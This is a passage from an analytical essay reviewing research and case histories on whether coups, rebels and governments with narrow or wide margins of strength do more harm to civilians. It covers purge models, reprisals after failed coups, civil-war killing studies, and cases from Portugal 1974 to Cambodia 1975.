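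Rulers are most likely to lose office in those first two years, but repression isn't necessarily worst then, because the risk of losing office differs from the risk of another coup. Some coup leaders hand power to an elected government, as Niger's did in 2011, and count as having left office even though nobody forced them out. Among dictators, the risk of a successful coup follows almost the opposite pattern to the risk of losing office.

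### Purges by rulers who are temporarily strong

Purging rivals is dangerous because they may attempt a coup before they lose their positions. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf's supporters overthrew Sharif within hours. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks why a ruler who already fears a coup would risk provoking one.

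In Sudduth's model, rivals could overthrow the ruler with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> now and *p*<sub>2</sub> later. A purge of size *c* reduces the later probability to *p*<sub>2</sub>/(1 + *c*), but has no immediate effect, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while. The rivals tolerate the purge if waiting gives them at least as good a chance as striking at once. The largest purge the ruler can get away with is therefore

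*c* = *p*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1.

If the rivals have a 20% chance now and would have a 50% chance later, *c* is 1.5, and the purge reduces their later chance to 20%. If they already have a 50% chance, any purge will provoke a coup. So rulers should purge when their rivals are temporarily weak.

Sudduth argues that a new ruler's rivals are weak just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that he has enough support among armed officers to take power, so anyone who dislikes him expects to find few allies. Plotting becomes easier as that evidence goes out of date.

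Data on 438 rulers in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 fit this account. Rulers who came to power in a coup were less likely than other rulers to fall to another coup during roughly their first three years. They were more likely to purge the security forces during roughly their first six years. Rulers who came to power in other ways were least likely to purge at the beginning of their rule, when their risk of a coup was highest.

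The pattern also held within countries. Rulers were more likely to purge, and to remove more senior officers, when coup risk was low for their country. *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (2023) describes a later analysis that combines several indicators of coup risk and again finds that rulers do less to protect themselves from coups as the risk rises.

A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, responded with a coup. Other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry's government executed him.

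The rulers who purge most are those in the least immediate danger, which is a problem for the idea that only insecure winners turn on their rivals. But they are not secure in the long run. They purge while they are strong because they expect their rivals to recover.

Sudduth's model can separate the two. In the second period, the ruler must give his rivals a share of the country's resources to stop them from attempting a coup. If a successful coup would be worth π to them, a purge reduces that share by π(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>). The ruler purges only if this saving at least equals the cost of the purge. The table uses invented probabilities and sets π at 0.8.

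| Ruler | Rivals' chance now | Rivals' chance later | Share of resources a purge saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak now and later | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Strong for now | 20% | 50% | 24% |
| Strong for good | 1% | 3% | 1.6% |

The first ruler can't purge safely, the second has by far the strongest reason to purge, and the third has little to gain from it. The model therefore contradicts the claim if we compare the first two rulers, but is consistent with it if we compare the last two. A winner with a decisive advantage has little reason to purge if he expects to keep it, but one whose advantage will soon shrink may be more dangerous than a winner who was never strong.

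However, a purge in Sudduth's data usually means that an officer lost his job or rank rather than his life, and the data exclude officers whom the new ruler punished for fighting against the coup. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* reports that imprisonment was the most common way of purging elites in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. Most of the people in these datasets are also the ruler's potential opponents, so their deaths don't count as collateral damage.

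Only the most secure rulers may be able to carry out the deadliest purges. Sudduth points out that killing a large number of elites requires a secret police or similar force completely under the ruler's control, and a ruler who has one has usually consolidated his power already. If so, capability makes mass killing possible, whether it increases or reduces the ruler's motive to kill.

Purges can also bring lasting stability without mass killing. According to *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua escaped a cycle of coups by purging rivals from the security forces and co-opting or exiling civilian opponents. Their dictatorships lasted unusually long. Any estimate of the total harm would have to include what those governments did over the following decades, as well as the coups they prevented.

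### Repression by rulers who survive a coup

Weak plotters typically fail, and much of the harm that follows comes from the government they tried to overthrow. After a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea in 1969, President Nguema began a wave of repression and suspended the constitution. *Coups and Regimes* notes that punishment sometimes extends to the plotters' families, who are bystanders.

Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, argue that a failed coup helps a ruler by exposing his opponents and giving him a pretext to remove both them and people who had nothing to do with the plot. Bjørnskov, Freytag and Gutmann (2022), in *Coups and the Dynamics of Media Freedom*, make a similar point about journalists and suggest that elected governments, which normally face tighter limits on repression, may depend more on such a pretext than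 dictators do.

Dahl and Gleditsch cite research by Easton and Siverson on how rulers use purges to regain control after a coup attempt. In an earlier work, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013), Sudduth explains that rulers can do this safely because a failed coup, like a successful one, makes other officers doubt that enough people would join the next attempt.

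Dictators who survive coup attempts also tend to gain more personal control over the security forces and the ruling party, which another group of researchers measured on a personalism scale from 0 to 1. The average dictator's score rose by 0.06 in a year when he survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without one. Their statistical model, based on 139 failed coups between 1946 and 2010, predicts that the score rises from about 0.37 to 0.50 within two years of a failed coup.

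Libya is one example. Muammar Gaddafi at first ruled with a council of twelve officers, and by 1974 his power seemed to be declining. After some council members took part in a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five, and two years later he abolished it. He also began to fill sensitive security posts with members of his tribe.

If a failed coup leads a dictator to concentrate power, it could still be causing deaths many years later, because personalist dictators tend to use more violent repression. Researchers who compare only the years just before and after the coup would miss these deaths. The deaths would be hard to attribute to the coup anyway, since a dictator like Gaddafi might have concentrated power without it.

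Failed coups don't always make rulers more repressive. In June 1990, crowds in Zambia's capital celebrated a radio announcement that soldiers had overthrown President Kenneth Kaunda. The coup failed, but Kaunda later allowed multiparty elections and lost them. Powell and colleagues doubt that failed coups cause many transitions like Zambia's. They think a failed coup usually lets a ruler go further in the direction he had already chosen, whether toward reform or greater autocracy.

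The harm after a failed coup may depend heavily on the ruler's aims and perhaps not much on how strong the plotters were. A hopeless attempt by a few captains could give the ruler as good a pretext for mass arrests as one that nearly succeeded. But a near success might frighten him more and lead him to suspect more people. Researchers have not separated hopeless attempts from near successes.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a ruler learns from a failed coup. Those who study personalism say that it reveals who his enemies are, while Curtice and Arnon say that retaliation lasts longer because he has trouble identifying them. Both may be true, since he can know which officers joined the coup without knowing which ones were waiting to see who would win. Those who waited are harder to find, and a search for them is more likely to harm innocent people.

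### Adding reprisals to harm per attempt

These reprisals could change whether weak or strong actors do more harm per attempt. Combat officers succeed in 29% of coups and elite officers in 76.4%, as Albrecht and colleagues found. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the winner of a successful coup kills 100 people in the following year and that the survivor of a failed one kills 60. The expected death toll is then

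0.29 × 100 + 0.71 × 60 ≈ 72 for an attempt by combat officers, and

0.764 × 100 + 0.236 × 60 ≈ 91 for an attempt by elite officers.

But if retaliation after a failed coup continues at the same rate for a second year, each failure leads to 120 deaths instead of 60. The totals become about 114 for combat officers and 105 for elite officers, so the weaker group now does more harm.

If deaths after a coup attempt depend only on whether it succeeds, and failed coups lead to more deaths than successful ones, then weaker actors cause more deaths per attempt because they fail more often. Curtice and Arnon's finding about longer retaliation makes this more plausible, but they measured respect for rights, not the number of people killed. Some of those killings would also have happened without a coup. Powell and colleagues point out that plotters often strike to stop something the ruler is already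 doing, which may include a crackdown.

### The missing measure of margin

These studies classify coups by whether they succeeded, what kind of regime followed or which government fell. None of them measures how much more capable the seizer was than the people resisting him. They also don't separate quick, bloodless coups from long and violent ones, so they can't show whether the quick, bloodless ones lead to less killing afterwards.

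Sudduth's estimate of coup risk comes closest to measuring a ruler's margin of power over his rivals. It describes how secure he is against them in a given year, so it is a reasonable measure of his margin during consolidation. But it doesn't measure his margin when he took power, and Sudduth uses it to predict purges rather than deaths.

A more direct test would estimate each coup's chance of success from information available beforehand, then compare state killings after the successful ones. The thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* already models the chance of success. The main obstacle is the small number of cases with good data on killings. Of the 49 attempts with counts for the 12 months before and after, only 19 succeeded, and seven of those led to democracies with no recorded killings. With only 12 coups left, a single massacre like Guinea's could determine the result.

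## Studies of civilian killing by weak and strong rebels and governments

Civil wars provide many more cases than coups do. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records one-sided violence by governments and rebel groups, and other datasets include ratings of rebel strength, so researchers can look for a direct link between strength and the killing of civilians.

Page Fortna, in *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*, gives another reason to study these wars. All rebel groups have a serious grievance against the state and can organise violence, but only some use terrorism. Comparing them can therefore show why armed groups choose a particular method, as distinct from why people rebel.

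These studies cover only part of the range of capability that matters for the claim. Rebels very rarely match the government they are fighting, so even a "strong" rebel group is usually the weaker side. Studies of rebels therefore mostly compare groups that have little chance of winning with groups that have a better chance. Governments already hold power, so studies of their killing are better evidence about consolidating power than about seizing it.

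### Rebels and the people they depend on

*Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians* (Wood, 2010) found that relatively capable rebels kill fewer civilians than weaker ones. Wood argues that rebels can win people's support with benefits, such as security, or compel it with violence. Weak groups have few benefits to offer, so they rely more on violence.

For example, suppose a villager would gain $50 by telling the army where the rebels sleep. A rebel group that rewards loyalty with $60 worth of protection doesn't need to threaten him. A group that can offer only $10 worth has to threaten him with a loss of at least $40, and it may kill informers to make the threat believable.

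In Wood's account, weak rebels kill civilians because they need their help and can't pay for it, which is a different motive from the fear Christiano described.

Wood also found that when the government attacks civilians indiscriminately, weak rebel groups sharply increase their own killing of civilians, while stronger groups kill comparatively few as the government's violence escalates. Frightened people may be looking for protection, which only a strong group can credibly offer.

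A later study, *Opportunities to kill or incentives for restraint?* (Wood 2014), covers conflicts between 1989 and 2009 and takes account of where rebels get their resources. Among rebels that rely on local support, more capable groups kill fewer civilians than weaker ones, but among rebels with other sources of support, more capable groups kill more.

Whether a group kills more or fewer civilians as it grows stronger therefore depends on how much it relies on them. A group that needs the villagers has reason to stop killing them once it can offer them something better. If a foreign sponsor pays for its weapons, the group has less to lose by killing them, and growing stronger mostly gives it more opportunities to do so.

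The average effect of capability across rebel groups therefore also depends on which groups are in the sample. Suppose greater capability prevents ten killings by each group that relies on local support and causes ten more by each group that doesn't. The average effect is six fewer killings per group if 80% of groups rely on local support, but zero if half do. Wood's 2010 result could hold for the average rebel group but poorly predict the behavior of an actor that doesn't need anyone's support.

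Rebels' dependence on civilian support also seems to matter. Mehrl (2021), in *The Effect of Child Soldiers on Rebel Violence against Civilians*, found that rebels who use child soldiers kill more civilians, but only if they lack civilian support. Groups that have this support may control their recruits more tightly to avoid losing it.

### Terrorism as a weapon of the weak

Fortna (2023), in *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, used data on rebel groups from 1970 to 2013 to test the common assumption that armed groups use terrorism when they are too weak to fight in other ways. She counted deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as bombing a bus or a public market, and the deaths they caused.

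Fortna measured rebels' weakness in many ways, including their fighting capacity relative to the government, their popular support, whether they held territory, whether they had mountains or forests to hide in, and how long the conflict had lasted. None of these measures had a consistent, statistically significant relationship with terrorism.

A few results did suggest a link between a group's strength and its use of terrorism. Groups at least as strong as the government appeared less likely to use terrorism, but there were very few of them, and al-Shabaab in Somalia was an exception. In ethnic conflicts, groups with less popular support killed more people through terrorism but didn't carry out more attacks. Contrary to the usual view, groups on the verge of defeat may have been less likely to use terrorism.

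The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka fit that view poorly. They were the only rebels in recent decades with both air and naval forces, and they were notorious for terrorism.

Fortna's results don't necessarily conflict with Wood's. Wood explains killing that pressures the people the rebels live among, whereas bombing a bus pressures the government. A weak group might kill many suspected informers without ever bombing a market. UCDP's data on one-sided violence can include both kinds of killing, but Fortna's measure leaves out killings of suspected informers.

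The possible drop in terrorism among groups as strong as the government is the most interesting result for the claim about narrow margins. Very weak groups were no more likely to use terrorism than weak ones, so capability may make little difference until a group is nearly as strong as the government. But there were so few groups at that level that this evidence is only suggestive.

### Governments with strong and weak armies

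In 2008, the forces of Somalia's transitional government shelled residential areas of Mogadishu as they gradually lost the city to Islamist rebels. Observers blamed the government's weakness for its atrocities. Sri Lanka's army was far stronger, with a budget more than 30 times as large, but in May 2009 it shelled an area near a No Fire Zone and killed or wounded 430 Tamil civilians.

*Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae, 2025) opens with these cases and then studies 60 governments and 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. Each observation is one year of one government's conflict with one group. The main outcome is whether the government killed at least 25 civilians in one-sided violence, which happened in 35% of the 848 observations. The measure of military capacity combines the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier.

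Chae found no relationship on average between military capacity and killing, but the effects were opposite in different kinds of country. The table shows how the probability of killing changes when military capacity rises from its mean to one standard deviation above it.

| Situation | Change in the probability of killing |
|---|---|
| Full dictatorship | +27.8 percentage points |
| Halfway between dictatorship and democracy | +9.6 points |
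| Full democracy | −8.7 points |
| Rebels linked to a politically excluded ethnic group | +15.6 points |
| Rebels linked only to ethnic groups with a share of power | −6.1 points |

Chae explains the difference by how much political punishment a government faces for killing civilians. Voters, courts and legislatures can punish an elected government, while a dictator faces fewer obstacles. Members of an excluded ethnic group often have little political power even in a democracy. Where a government faces little punishment, a stronger army makes killing civilians easier.

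In related tests, autocracies with more military capacity had worse records on killings and disappearances, but not on torture or political imprisonment. Chae suggests that these governments mainly wanted to get rid of people. Bureaucratic capacity didn't have the same effect, which is some evidence that the army matters, not just the state's general competence. Spending per soldier, one alternative measure of military capacity, didn't predict ethnically targeted killing.

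Chae's models partly separate a government's capacity from its margin over the rebels by controlling for the rebels' strength, rated from 1 to 4. They compare governments that have different armies but face rebels with similar ratings, so the results mainly reflect the effect of having more means to kill.

The estimates for rebel strength are closer to a test of margin. In a model of how many civilians the government killed, each step up the rebel strength scale was associated with about 4.3 times as many deaths. This fits the claim, because a government facing stronger rebels has a smaller margin. But rebel strength had no clear effect in the main models of whether governments killed any civilians. Chae also included it only as a control, and it may reflect other things that make a war more brutal.

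The study uses yearly data, so it could miss lives saved when a wide margin in capability shortens a war. Suppose a strong government kills 100 civilians a year and wins in two years, while a weak one kills 50 a year for ten years. The strong government looks twice as deadly in yearly data, but it kills 200 civilians in total and the weak one kills 500. Chae's models also hold battle deaths constant, which partly removes any benefit from less intense fighting.

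### Control and information

A side that is much weaker in conventional strength may hide among civilians and fight a guerrilla war instead of giving up. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) classify civil wars partly by the relative military capacity of the two sides, and find that the type of warfare affects how severe wars are, how long they last and how they end. Researchers disagree about whether guerrilla wars produce more mass killing than conventional ones.

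In a guerrilla war, each side wants to stop civilians from helping the other, so it needs to know who the informers are. Stathis Kalyvas argued in 2006 that an armed group's ability to identify them depends on how firmly it controls an area. Where its control is firm, people will report informers, so hardly anyone dares to inform. Where it has very little control, it can't tell who is guilty, and killing the wrong people turns others against it. He concluded that selective killing is most likely at intermediate levels of control.

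Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) model this as a game in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*. An informer gains *r* if he gets away with it and loses 1 if the group kills him. The group loses *s* if a leak succeeds and a further *c* if it kills an innocent suspect. The group's control of the territory, α, ranges from 0 to 1 and is also its chance of correctly identifying the informer.

If the group releases a suspect, it loses *s*. If it kills him, it has the wrong person with probability 1 − α and loses *s* + *c*, so it does better to kill when

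α > *c*/(*s* + *c*).

The informer expects to gain (1 − α)*r* − α. He therefore informs as long as

α ≤ *r*/(1 + *r*).

Killing happens only between these two levels of control, which are 25% and 50% if *s* is 0.6, *c* is 0.2 and *r* is 1. Within this range, between half and three quarters of the people the group kills are innocent. If people dislike the group enough to raise *r* to 3, the killing continues until its control reaches 75%.

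Kikuta and colleagues then add Fearon's bargaining model, so that the group and its enemy can divide control instead of fighting. Such deals are common and often unspoken. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, a government militia ruled during the day and the Viet Cong collected taxes at night. A deal like this avoids a battle but can leave a group with just enough control to make killing suspects worthwhile.

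The table applies their model to the figures above, with *r* set to 1 and a battle in which each side loses 0.1. It shows what the group currently in control does, depending on its chance of winning a battle.

| Cost of killing an innocent person (*c*) | Makes a deal and spares suspects | Makes a deal and kills suspects | Fights a battle | Makes a deal that deters informers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
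| 0.2 | Below 19% | 19–50% | 50–63% | Above 63% |
| 0.5 | Below 35% | Never | 35–63% | Above 63% |

In the first row, groups of medium strength kill the most, much as the claim predicts. The weakest groups can't identify informers, and the strongest don't need to kill them because the threat is enough. However, the groups that kill have no better than an even chance of winning a battle. Groups with slightly better odds prefer to fight.

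In the second row, a higher penalty stops the killing of suspects but makes battles happen over a much wider range. Bystanders may die in those battles, and data on one-sided violence would exclude their deaths. Kikuta and colleagues warn that policies to deter attacks on civilians could have this effect.

Their model yields no general prediction about capability, because either of two opposing effects can be larger. A stronger group is more likely to win a battle, but it can also demand a better deal, which gives it more control and makes its killing more accurate.

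### Desperation, losses and weak command

The political scientist Alexander Downes argues that armies attack civilians when a long war has made them desperate. The armies may hope to gain a quick advantage or reduce their own losses. Chae adds that a government with a weak army is less sure of staying in power, so it has less reason to worry about the long-term consequences of attacking civilians.

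This mechanism probably fits the claim best. Lanchester's model implies that evenly matched sides fight longer, which gives both more time to become desperate. A decisively superior actor might win before either side reaches that point. The eventual loser would do some of the killing, so a study that counted only the winner's victims would understate the harm from a narrow gap in capability.

Lisa Hultman made a related argument in 2007, suggesting that rebels who lose battles turn on civilians to make the war more damaging for the government. In *From Loss to Looting?* (2014), Wood proposes a different reason: heavy losses leave rebels urgently short of supplies and tempt them to take what they need by force. He also notes that losses could in principle reduce violence against civilians, because a group that has lost many of its fighters has fewer people to carry out attacks.

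Fortna's finding about groups on the verge of defeat is a problem for a simple theory of desperation. One possible explanation is that desperation changes the kind of violence rebels use. Rebels who are short of food may rob and kill villagers but not plan a bombing campaign in the capital, because that takes time and organisation.

Oswald, Sauter and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Roof of Rebels*, found that the period just after rebels captured territory in Sierra Leone was remarkably violent for civilians. They argue that the rebels were trying to make people in the new areas comply. So a group can become more dangerous for a while as it grows stronger, because it has just acquired a population that it doesn't yet control. A new ruler faces the same problem while consolidating power.

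Some killings serve no strategy, as when soldiers take revenge or rob people against orders, and a weak army may be unable to stop them. *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (Ottmann 2012), a study of rebels in sub-Saharan Africa, found that groups with divided leaders were more likely to start killing civilians. A group with plenty of fighters and weapons can still have divided leaders, so troop numbers don't measure a group's control over its own members, which is also part of its capability.

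### Reverse causation and missing deaths

Killing civilians can change how strong a group is. Rebels who massacre villagers may lose recruits and information, and end up weaker than they would otherwise have been. Weaker groups would then tend to have killed more civilians, even if their weakness did not cause the killing.

For governments, the bias could run in the opposite direction, because a government that plans to attack an ethnic minority may expand its army first. Chae uses military capacity from the previous year, which helps if governments expand their armies in response to the violence, but not if they expand them to prepare for it.

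The choice of conflicts may also be biased. Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2020) found that ethnic groups are more likely to enter a civil war if the state has targeted them. Some excluded groups may therefore be in Chae's data because a capable government was already killing them. The data would also omit governments that frightened such groups into submission without a war.

Kikuta and colleagues point out a similar problem with studies of territorial control. In their model, a group accepts partial control when it expects killing to work better than a battle. Places with partial control would have more killing partly because killing works well there, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of control itself.

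The death counts also make weak groups look less violent than they are, because UCDP includes one-sided violence only if an actor kills at least 25 civilians in a year. Suppose a group of 200 fighters kills 20 civilians in a year and a group of 10,000 kills 500. The small group kills twice as many people per fighter, but the data would show 0 deaths for it and 500 for the large one.

Governments can make themselves look less violent by leaving the killing to militias. Chae cites a 2009 warning from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that this might explain an apparent fall in killing by governments. Militias linked to the government were present in 86% of the observations in Chae's study. If capable governments are better at hiding their role, the true effect of military capacity in dictatorships could be larger than the estimate.

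Shelling is especially hard to classify. When an army shells a crowded district, the civilian deaths count as one-sided violence if it meant to kill civilians, but probably not if it was aiming at rebels and didn't care who else died. Armies with a lot of artillery can kill many civilians this way.

### How need and means combine

An actor that becomes stronger usually has less need to kill civilians but more means to do it. A simple formula can show why this leads to such different results. Let *k* be capability, from 0 to 1, and let the need to kill be 1 − *k*. Let *b* stand for any other reasons to kill, such as ethnic hatred, minus the cost of losing people's help or provoking their objections. The amount of killing is then

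*k*(1 − *k* + *b*),

or zero if the part in brackets is negative.

| Balance of other reasons (*b*) | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.75 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (restraint is stronger) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (evenly balanced) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 (reasons to kill are stronger) | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the three patterns resemble the findings. The top row, where killing peaks at about *k* = 0.25 and stops once *k* reaches 0.5, is like the findings on rebels who rely on local support. The bottom row, where killing keeps rising, is like those on dictatorships fighting an excluded ethnic group. A study that mixed the two kinds of conflict could easily find no average effect, as Chae did before separating democracies from dictatorships.

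If an actor becomes able to win at about *k* = 0.5, the claim describes the middle row well. In the top row, the actors that kill the most are too weak to win. In the bottom row, a decisively superior actor does more harm than a barely capable one. Which row applies depends on whose help the actor needs and whose objections could hurt it. The people who object can live abroad. Jessica Stanton argues that governments and rebels have reason to hold back when they want support from abroad as well as at home.

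An actor can also change rows when it wins. Rebels who needed villagers to feed and hide them may be able to live on oil revenue once they hold the capital. They would then be both stronger and less dependent on villagers, so their restraint during the war may be a poor guide to how they will treat people afterwards.

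## Case histories of seizures with wide and narrow margins

Case histories can sometimes show what each side believed about its chances, or whether a massacre came from fear, which datasets rarely record. The seven cases here range from a nearly bloodless coup to some of the worst mass killing of the twentieth century. They were chosen to include extremes, so they show how widely outcomes vary but not how often each outcome occurs.

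### Portugal, April 1974

A movement of mostly mid-ranking officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 19 hours. According to historian Irene Flunser Pimentel's *O 25 de Abril de 1974 e a PIDE/DGS* (2024), the head of the political police told the defence minister that night that he could sleep soundly. At 3:16 a.m., the defence minister phoned the army minister, who assured him that all was quiet. The rebels had already taken the army's northern headquarters and were listening to the call. Two hours later, the army minister asked a rebel column for protection because he thought it was on his side.

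The government nominally commanded the rest of the armed forces, a militarised police force and the political police. But more than 8,000 soldiers had died in Portugal's colonial wars in Africa, and officers expected to take the blame for a defeat they saw as political. When a frigate on the river Tagus was ordered to shell the rebels, one of its officers refused to open fire, and the crew backed him.

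The rebels also used limited force. Captain Salgueiro Maia's troops surrounded the barracks where the prime minister had taken refuge. According to Sul Informação, Maia said a week later that his men had orders to respond only to direct fire, but they fired several volleys at the building before the prime minister surrendered.

About half a dozen people died that day. The political police killed four of them and injured several dozen other people by firing from inside their headquarters on the crowd surrounding it, according to Museu do Aljube's *April 25, 1974*. The political police probably had more to fear from a new government than anyone else did, so it isn't surprising that they were the ones who fired.

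These captains had a wide margin because hardly anyone would fight for the government, although a dataset based on rank would count them as weak. They had been slow to see that the government had so few defenders. At a meeting in December 1973, only 11 officers voted for a coup, while 173 voted to continue by legal means. On 16 March 1974, a smaller group tried to overthrow the same government and failed. Pimentel thinks this failure mattered a great deal because it taught the remaining conspirators to be more secretive.

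Few people died in Portugal as the new rulers consolidated power. But Portugal also gave up its colonies, and later wars in Angola, Mozambique and East Timor killed hundreds of thousands of people. Blaming the coup for all of those deaths would be hard to justify, especially since it also ended three colonial wars.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The men who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included his vice-president, his defence minister and the head of the KGB. They sent several thousand soldiers and hundreds of armoured vehicles into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin opposed them from the parliament building with some armed guards and a crowd of tens of thousands. The plotters seem to have expected a show of force to be enough, since they neither arrested Yeltsin nor cut off his communications.

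The coup lasted about three days, and three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. There were no mass reprisals, and the surviving plotters received an amnesty in 1994.

Orbach emphasises that neither side could silence the other, and that Yeltsin's side relied more on skilful handling of the media than on coercion. In terms of Singh's coordination theory, the plotters had a wide margin in force but not in people's expectations about who would win.

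The low death toll depended on the plotters' decision not to storm the parliament. An assault through the crowd could have killed hundreds of people. In October 1993, tanks shelled the same building on Yeltsin's orders, and the official death toll for that crisis was 147.

The 1991 coup failed, so it provides no evidence about how much harm successful seizures cause. It does show that an actor with far more force than its opponents can fail without doing much harm if it doubts its own soldiers will obey.

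### Sudan since April 2023

Sudan's war began as a dispute between two generals who had seized power together in 2021. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led the army, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Burhan wanted to absorb the RSF into the army within two years, while Hemedti wanted the process to take ten, according to AFP's *Who is fighting in Sudan?* (2023).

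This resembles the commitment problem in Fearon's model. The generals could have agreed on the midpoint of six years, but once Hemedti's fighters belonged to the army, he would have had no way to make Burhan keep his promises.

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were almost evenly matched. AFP gives estimates of about 100,000 soldiers for the army and 40,000 to 100,000 fighters for the RSF. It quotes the Sudan specialist Alex de Waal, who considered them comparable in size and combat capacity. The army had warplanes and artillery, while the RSF already held strategic positions in the capital, Khartoum.

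Mashamoun (2024) explains in *Sudan* that both generals expected to win quickly. The RSF hoped to capture Burhan and his senior commanders. Burhan's side relied on its heavy weapons and on persuading army officers seconded to the RSF to leave, and about 480 did. Overconfidence on both sides is another of Fearon's causes of war.

According to African Arguments' *Why the RSF's Rapid Takeover Strategy in Sudan Failed*, the RSF's plan might have worked in the first few days, but the RSF had no good alternative once the army's leaders escaped. It had also lost much of the advantage of surprise because most senior army officers, according to Africa Confidential, had expected a fight.

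The RSF seized most of Khartoum early in the war, according to the International Crisis Group (2024). The conflict monitor ACLED (2025) reports that the army took 23 months to recover the presidential palace. In August 2026, CFR's *Civil War in Sudan* reported that the army held the capital while the RSF controlled much of Darfur and was besieging the city of El-Obeid.

Nobody knows how many people have died in Sudan's war. Nzuki, Virzi and Parker, in *The Sudan War in 10 Charts*, give a range of 150,000 to 400,000, which includes deaths from hunger and lack of health care. ACLED had counted at least 59,000 reported deaths from political violence by April 2026, according to The Independent's *Officials warn Sudan conflict has been 'abandoned' as war enters fourth year* (2026).

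Researchers can estimate unrecorded deaths by comparing several lists of the dead. Suppose two independent lists each have 100 names, and 10 names appear on both. Each list then includes a tenth of the names on the other, so the total number of deaths is probably around 1,000.

Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues (2025), in *War-time mortality in Sudan*, used a more elaborate version of this method with three lists. They estimated that 61,202 people died in Khartoum State in the first 14 months of the war, with a 95% confidence interval of 22,286 to 209,151. They attributed about 26,000 of these deaths to intentional injuries, more than ACLED had recorded for the whole country in that period.

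The larger figure includes people who would have died anyway, but Dahab and colleagues think the war probably raised mortality substantially. They found that deaths from starvation and disease across the country tended to increase over time. This fits the idea that a narrow margin harms bystanders partly by making a war last longer.

But some of the worst killing happened where one side had already won. The army withdrew from El-Fasher, its last stronghold in Darfur, in October 2025, after an 18-month siege. Nzuki and colleagues report that the RSF and its allies killed more than 6,000 people there in the first three days. Researchers at Yale estimate that at least 60,000 people died from the city's capture through the end of December.

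El-Fasher is also a major reason estimates of violent deaths in Sudan in 2025 range from about 19,000 to more than 70,000. ACLED counts only deaths it can link to a specific incident, while UCDP can enter a total for a whole city, as conflict researchers explain in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026).

Parity helps explain why the war lasted long enough for the RSF to besiege El-Fasher, but not why the RSF killed so many people who could no longer resist. UN investigators concluded that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide, and the US government had already found that the RSF committed genocide against the Masalit and other non-Arab groups in 2023. Hatred seems to explain these massacres better than fear of losing does.

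Both sides have also acquired more drones. The UN has confirmed at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). More than ten countries have taken sides in the war. Foreign weapons can keep a losing side fighting, so they may prolong the war and make it more destructive.

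Neither side has won in Sudan, so the war there is evidence about the harm done by an attempt between well-matched opponents, but not yet about the harm done when a seizure succeeds.

### Indonesia, 1965

On the night of 30 September 1965, a group of Indonesian officers sent soldiers to abduct the army's top generals. Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Untung of the presidential guard, had at most a few thousand troops in Jakarta. His men killed six generals and a lieutenant, but the defence minister escaped. General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve, regained control of the city within two days with little fighting.

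About a dozen people died in the attempt itself. In *Pretext for Mass Murder* (2006), the historian John Roosa argues that the plotters had counted on President Sukarno's support and didn't know what to do when he withheld it.

The army blamed the plot on the Indonesian Communist Party, which had about three million members. A few party leaders had helped with it, but almost none of the members could have known about it. Over the next six months or so, soldiers and civilian militias killed roughly 500,000 people. Estimates vary widely, and some are as high as a million.

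Geoffrey Robinson argues in *The Killing Season* (2018) that the army organised and encouraged the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which some early accounts described as a spontaneous result of local hatreds. He points out that mass killing began sooner where regional commanders were united and had enough troops, and later where they were divided or short of men. The army may well have feared the Communist Party because it was so large, but few of the party's members had weapons. If Robinson is right, the army's strength made the killing possible.

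How this case bears on the claim depends on who counts as the actor seizing power. If it is Untung, a weak actor did little damage himself but gave a much stronger actor a pretext for mass murder. The killings are probably the most extreme example of the reprisals that researchers have found after failed coups, and counting them would greatly increase any estimate of harm per attempt.

But Suharto also took power, gradually pushing Sukarno aside between 1965 and 1967. If he counts as the one who seized power, his case contradicts the claim, because he had an overwhelming margin over his victims and killed about half a million people while consolidating power.

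### Cambodia after April 1975

The Khmer Rouge, a communist rebel movement, captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975. The government's army was larger on paper, but its commanders had padded their payrolls with soldiers who didn't exist, and the rebels had cut the river route that supplied the city. The president had left the country more than two weeks earlier. Many residents were relieved and expected peace.

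The margin over the whole war was much narrower than the easy final victory made it look. The civil war had lasted five years and killed perhaps a quarter of a million people, some of them in American bombing.

Within days, the new rulers forced about two million people from the city into the countryside. Over the next four years, between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians, roughly a fifth or more of the population, died from execution, starvation, disease and overwork.

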